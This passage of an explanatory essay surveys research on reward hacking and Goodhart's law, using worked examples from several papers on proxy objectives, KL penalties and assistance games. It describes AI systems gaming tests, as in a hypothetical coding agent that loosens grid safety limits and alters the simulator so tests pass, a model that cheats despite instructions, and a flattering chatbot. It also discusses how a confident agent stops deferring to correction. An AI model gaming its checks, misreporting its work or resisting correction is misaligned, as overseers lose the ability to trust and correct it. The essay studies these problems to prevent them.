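A client who started at 20 per cent and tried slightly better offers would see quality rise slightly and profit fall, and would probably conclude that better offers reduce profit. But the best offer is just past the point where the contractor switches models. If the client could check which model the contractor used, a share of 30 per cent would be enough, and the client would keep 44.1, about 3 more than when the choice is hidden.

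Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They let a simulated client and contractor learn by trial and error, and both settled close to the predicted strategies. The questions had known answers, so the client could measure quality exactly. But a client who judges software by whether it passes the visible tests would again be paying for a proxy, and the contractor could save on computing by choosing a model good at passing those tests.

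## What makes an objective hold up when it is optimised hard

A client who pays for software that passes visible tests gives the contractor a reason to aim at the tests, which may then become a poorer measure of how well the software works. Goodhart's law is the general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it in these words in 1997.

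The law is too strong if taken literally. When Indian schools paid teachers bonuses based on test scores, pupils also learned more in subjects that carried no bonus. Computer scientists have therefore tried to prove when optimising a proxy must harm the designer, and how the designer can prevent that harm.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Wu and colleagues point out that if a teacher bases grades on the final exam alone, students may skip homework and classes and cram the night before. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models objectives that leave out things the designer values. In their model, the designer values several things and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy objective counts only some of these things, and the agent keeps raising it until it can go no higher.

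Suppose the designer's true objective is √x + √y, but the proxy is √x alone. Resources cap x + y at 2, and x and y both start at 0.25.

| x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The agent begins with spare resources, so it can raise x without reducing y. The proxy and the true value rise together during this stage, so a designer who stopped watching then would think the proxy was excellent. Once x reaches 1.75, the spare resources are used up and raising x further means reducing y. At that point x adds only 0.38 per unit to the true value, while y adds 1 per unit, so the true value falls as the proxy keeps rising.

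The designer still ends up better off than at the start, with 1.41 instead of 1, because y can't fall below zero. The damage can be much greater when y can go negative. Suppose the true value is (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)), x + y is still at most 2, and both start at 0. Each unit of y lost now lowers the true value by more than the one before. If y can fall to −3, the agent raises x to 5 and the true value drops from 0 to −18. If y can fall to −5, the true value drops to −146.

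Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that the agent will eventually push the true value to or below any given level if something the proxy omits can fall far enough. This holds for any method of optimisation and any proxy that omits something and rises with everything it counts. It requires that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when people care less about getting more of what they already have in plenty. If the designer instead valued x and y at a constant 1 per unit, the agent could swap all of y for x without doing harm.

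They illustrate the result with a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy counts, the true value rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level. A real company can't use the theorem to work out how far the things its proxy leaves out could fall, or how long that would take.

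### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when there is a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another could raise the proxy while lowering the true value. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward for each | Hackable? |
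|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen |

Leaving out one room is harmless here, but only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can instead clean each room with any probability, and the proxy again ignores the kitchen. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and never cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 in true value. If it cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 in true value. An agent that follows the proxy would therefore switch from the second policy to the first, which has much lower true value.

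Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a tiny range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or value them all equally, which makes it useless. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it leads to each state and action, so if the proxy and the true reward weight these frequencies in different proportions, some small change in the frequencies raises the policy's value under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

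The theorem applies to the set of all policies. It still applies if we consider only policies that score within a small margin of the best on the proxy, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

With a finite list of policies, however, a designer can always find an unhackable proxy that ignores some distinctions and keeps others, provided the frequencies of the policies don't all lie along one line. The robot's owner could do this when the robot's behaviour involved no chance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition about frequencies, which was missing from the original theorem. If the frequencies do lie along one line, any proxy must keep the true order, reverse it or rank all the policies equally.

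Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should check a trained policy before using it. But a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because their definition covers any pair of policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order, even if the difference is trivial or no agent would ever find them. It also covers excellent policies with poor proxy scores, which an agent is unlikely to find by accident. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

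Even with a perfect objective, an agent can go wrong if its model of the world is inaccurate, like the machine that kept predicting worms where there were none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an inaccurate model, and in this case even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee safety. Planning only a limited distance ahead can reduce the risk.

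*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies models of pay by Holmstrom and Milgrom and by Baker to AI, and reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion. Any finite set of checks covers only part of a richer goal, so an agent shifts effort to the part being checked. AI developers have one advantage over employers, because they can often calculate how a reward model responds to each feature of an answer.

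### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a utility company that rewards a highly capable coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulation tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent could loosen the limits and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. A designer can patch any fault that someone has noticed, so Marklund et al. ask how much information an objective would need to rule out all such faults in advance.

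In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer fixes an objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy that scores best. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is like an untrained robot with random controls, which will fall over and do little good or harm. The second is like an extremely capable robot with an arbitrary objective, which might rearrange the world into something worthless to people. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two baselines.

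In the simplest version, every outcome is either acceptable or not. Let s be the chance that an outcome is acceptable, p the chance that the agent can bring a given outcome about, and v the chance of an acceptable result that the designer insists on. Then

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))].

If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, the agent can reach one in a million, and the designer requires an acceptable result at least half the time, the part in square brackets is about 4, so the objective needs at least 4 million bits. The factor of 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective in effect needs a long list of acceptable outcomes in case most turn out to be out of reach.

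Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than a typical photograph, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. For the part in brackets to be that large, acceptable outcomes would have to be unimaginably rare. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it for any real system.

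The proof also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad would give the agent no reason to expect the next to be bad. This is a very strong assumption, since both people and reward models generalise from examples.

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption that one outcome's value reveals nothing about another's. They sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, though one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. They argue that this barely reduces the information an objective needs if the outcomes in a group are all possible or all impossible together. But suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then about 63 per cent, so 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. How much information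 a real objective needs therefore depends largely on how well the agent can generalise, which the theorem takes as given.

They also prove that a poor objective can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the baseline policies),

where λ is the optimisation pressure and the baseline policies are the best that one could choose in ignorance. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero will beat the baseline, as long as some baseline policies may turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the example with x and y, an agent that stops at 1.82 does better than one that does nothing or one that goes all the way. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists, but a designer who can't measure the true value doesn't know when to stop.

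### Staying close to known behaviour

A designer can also limit optimisation pressure by starting from a policy that works reasonably well and penalising departures from it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. For example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. When they trained self-driving cars in a simulator to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the drivers behind the blockage never reached it. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the link between speed and journey times had never been tested under those conditions.

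Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the ordinary policy, called the base policy, and let g be how far a new policy raises the average proxy reward. Let D measure how much the new policy changes the states and actions that occur. To calculate D, the designer divides each one's new frequency by its old frequency, averages these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1. This is called the chi-squared divergence. If rewards are in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

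true gain ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)D)] ÷ r.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst true reward that is still consistent with a given correlation. This gives a slightly stronger guarantee:

true gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

The table shows both guarantees for a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation.

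| Correlation r | Change in behaviour D | Original guarantee | Robust guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

The designer is sure to gain if the figure is positive, but may gain or lose if it is negative. A good proxy can therefore support a modest change in behaviour, but even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a large change is safe.

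The designer needs to know r to use either formula, and can't measure it without knowing something about the true reward. Both formulas also require the new policy to stay within states and actions that sometimes occur under the base policy. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad anywhere else, so neither formula can justify a plan that nobody has tried.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind on five tasks. In the pandemic task, the agent set lockdown rules, and its proxy reward ignored their political consequences. In the glucose task, it gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the tomato task, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered. The figures are true rewards, and higher is better.

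| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty, on changed actions | Chi-squared penalty, on changed states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

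Optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy every time. The glucose results show why it can matter whether a penalty applies only to actions or also to the states they lead to. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, each action looks almost identical to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that writes a single answer has no later states, so in that case the two columns differ only in the penalty formula.

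These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. Each figure is for the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who can't see the true reward would have to guess. The "true" reward for the chatbot was itself a larger reward model. The researchers did not train a chatbot directly on it, because it could also be hacked under enough optimisation pressure.

### When the usual penalty fails

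Developers of language models usually penalise a different measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

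Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². The model can then raise the chance of such answers to 10/t and otherwise behave as before.

| Error t | Old chance of a larger error | New chance | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

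The model almost always gives ordinary answers and, very occasionally, one that the proxy wildly overrates. The average proxy reward rises by about 20 each time, while the penalty shrinks towards nothing. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality, the overrated answers are no better than the others, so the true value doesn't rise. The chi-squared divergence would be about 100 in every row, so a penalty on that would still discourage this strategy, but with even heavier tails this divergence would shrink too.

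Kwa and colleagues also prove that gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that the errors and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and that the true value has no upper bound. They acknowledge that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

They then examined two open reward models. One gave ordinary chatbot answers scores that were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also searched for text strings that would earn unusually high scores. If a chatbot used the best of these in 1 per cent of its answers, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, while the KL divergence would be about 13. So this failure was not an immediate danger for that model. A developer can also rule it out by capping the reward.

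*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) weakens the reassurance from the test on ordinary answers. In its experiments, a program attacked a reward model by searching for token sequences with high scores, and the search itself produced heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, a related measure of change, the separate model's score usually rose and levelled off.

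The route training takes also matters. If a developer periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current model, the final optimum should be the same as with a single, weaker penalty. But in experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting led to a significantly higher true reward than training in a single stage. Theorems about the best policy for a given objective can't explain this difference, because they don't cover how training reaches a policy.

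### Treating the stated reward as evidence

So far the agent has taken the proxy literally. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent instead treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes the designer chose this reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, then considers which true goals would explain that choice.

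Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in summer and doesn't mention ice. In winter the robot finds a frozen path that would save time worth 2 points. A literal agent scores ice as 0 and takes the path. An agent that uses inverse reward design infers that the designer would have written the same reward whether ice was harmless or deserved a penalty of 10, because there was no ice in summer. If it assigns equal probability to each, the path's expected value is 2 − 5 = −3, and it goes around.

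The outcome depends on the robot's prior beliefs about ice. If it had put the chance of harm below 20 per cent, it would have crossed. The robot must also be able to recognise ice as something new that might matter. An agent that sees the frozen path as only a smooth grey surface will not be uncertain about it. A very cautious agent, however, might refuse to go anywhere unfamiliar.

An agent can also learn from a person as it works. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described in 2016, the person and the agent share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent learns about it from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach it. Unlike most principal–agent problems, this one involves no conflict of interest, and the only difficulty left is that the agent doesn't know the reward.

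That ignorance gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 2 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −3. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 on average. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person always judges correctly, the average rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Even if the person is wrong 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.48 on average.

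The incentive to defer disappears when the machine becomes confident. If it is 90 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 1.5, while deferring to the person who errs 30 per cent of the time is worth 1.17. Going ahead is the right choice if the machine's confidence is justified, but if it has misread the person's goals, it will stop deferring when it most needs correction.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) objects that assistance games need strong assumptions about how rational people are, and that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A boy who stays in the park may love it or fear the walk home, and a person who scrolls for an hour may be enjoying it or unable to stop.

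Singha's method gives less weight to rewards where the agent's several estimates disagree, or where human raters do, rather than trying to work out the true goal. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small grid worlds with simulated raters. The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where there is disagreement, but people can also agree on a bad answer, as users seem to have done when they rated the flattering version of GPT-4o highly.

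### Revising the objective as results arrive

The designer doesn't have to get the objective right in advance if they can change it later. In the example with x and y, the agent reaches a true value of 1.82 by raising x to 1.75. If the designer then replaces the proxy √x with √y, the agent moves resources from x back to y. When each is at 1, the true value is 2, the highest possible. If the designer doesn't intervene again, the agent continues until x is 0 and the true value is 1.41 again.

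Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work more generally. At each review, the designer rewards the things that would currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the reviews are frequent enough, the true value rises until the designer can no longer tell which of the leading candidates belongs in the proxy. This requires an agent that doesn't waste resources. A wasteful agent might destroy a lot of y to gain a little x, and the designer could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off at once.

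They also consider an agent that leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged. With y fixed at 0.25, it would stop at 1.82 without any review. If the designer combines this restriction with regular revisions, the agent eventually reaches the best possible state. But a proxy leaves out countless things, and an agent can hardly do anything useful without affecting some of them.

Marklund and colleagues also favour revising objectives. Their theorem on the information an objective needs doesn't cover an agent whose objective changes as it works. The designer can correct what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such revision would prevent a catastrophe to later work.

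All these methods depend on the designer noticing the harm in time. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A loosened safety limit on a power grid might go unnoticed until it caused a blackout. The agent must also let the designer change its objective, which an agent confident in its current objective has little reason to do.

### How people cope with incomplete contracts

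Contracts between people are also incomplete, yet most of them work reasonably well. If a hurricane destroys a crop that a farmer has promised to deliver, the farmer and the buyer can use the customs of the trade and ordinary ideas of fairness to settle what the wording of their contract doesn't cover. If they still disagree, a court can decide what the contract implies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI needs similar support, and propose that researchers build machines that can use the norms and laws around them to fill the gaps in a reward.

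A removal worker paid by the box will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the customer would be angry if it broke, and might also lose the job or have to pay for the damage. To behave the same way, a machine needs both that knowledge and a reason to act on it.

Language models already encode a great deal of knowledge about human norms, but in METR's experiment, asking a model not to cheat did little to stop it. Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they trained Claude on good advice and on the reasons behind its constitution, a document that, like a contract, leaves much to judgement. Such training may supply some of the missing motivation to follow norms, though it doesn't always carry over to new situations.

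Norms and courts also have gaps. Communities disagree about what is fair, courts can take years to decide, and people already find legal ways around the purpose of tax laws. A very capable machine could find many more, faster than lawmakers could respond. If developers trained it on predictions of what a court or a community would accept, those predictions would also be a proxy, and the machine might learn to win approval for things that people would reject if they understood them better.
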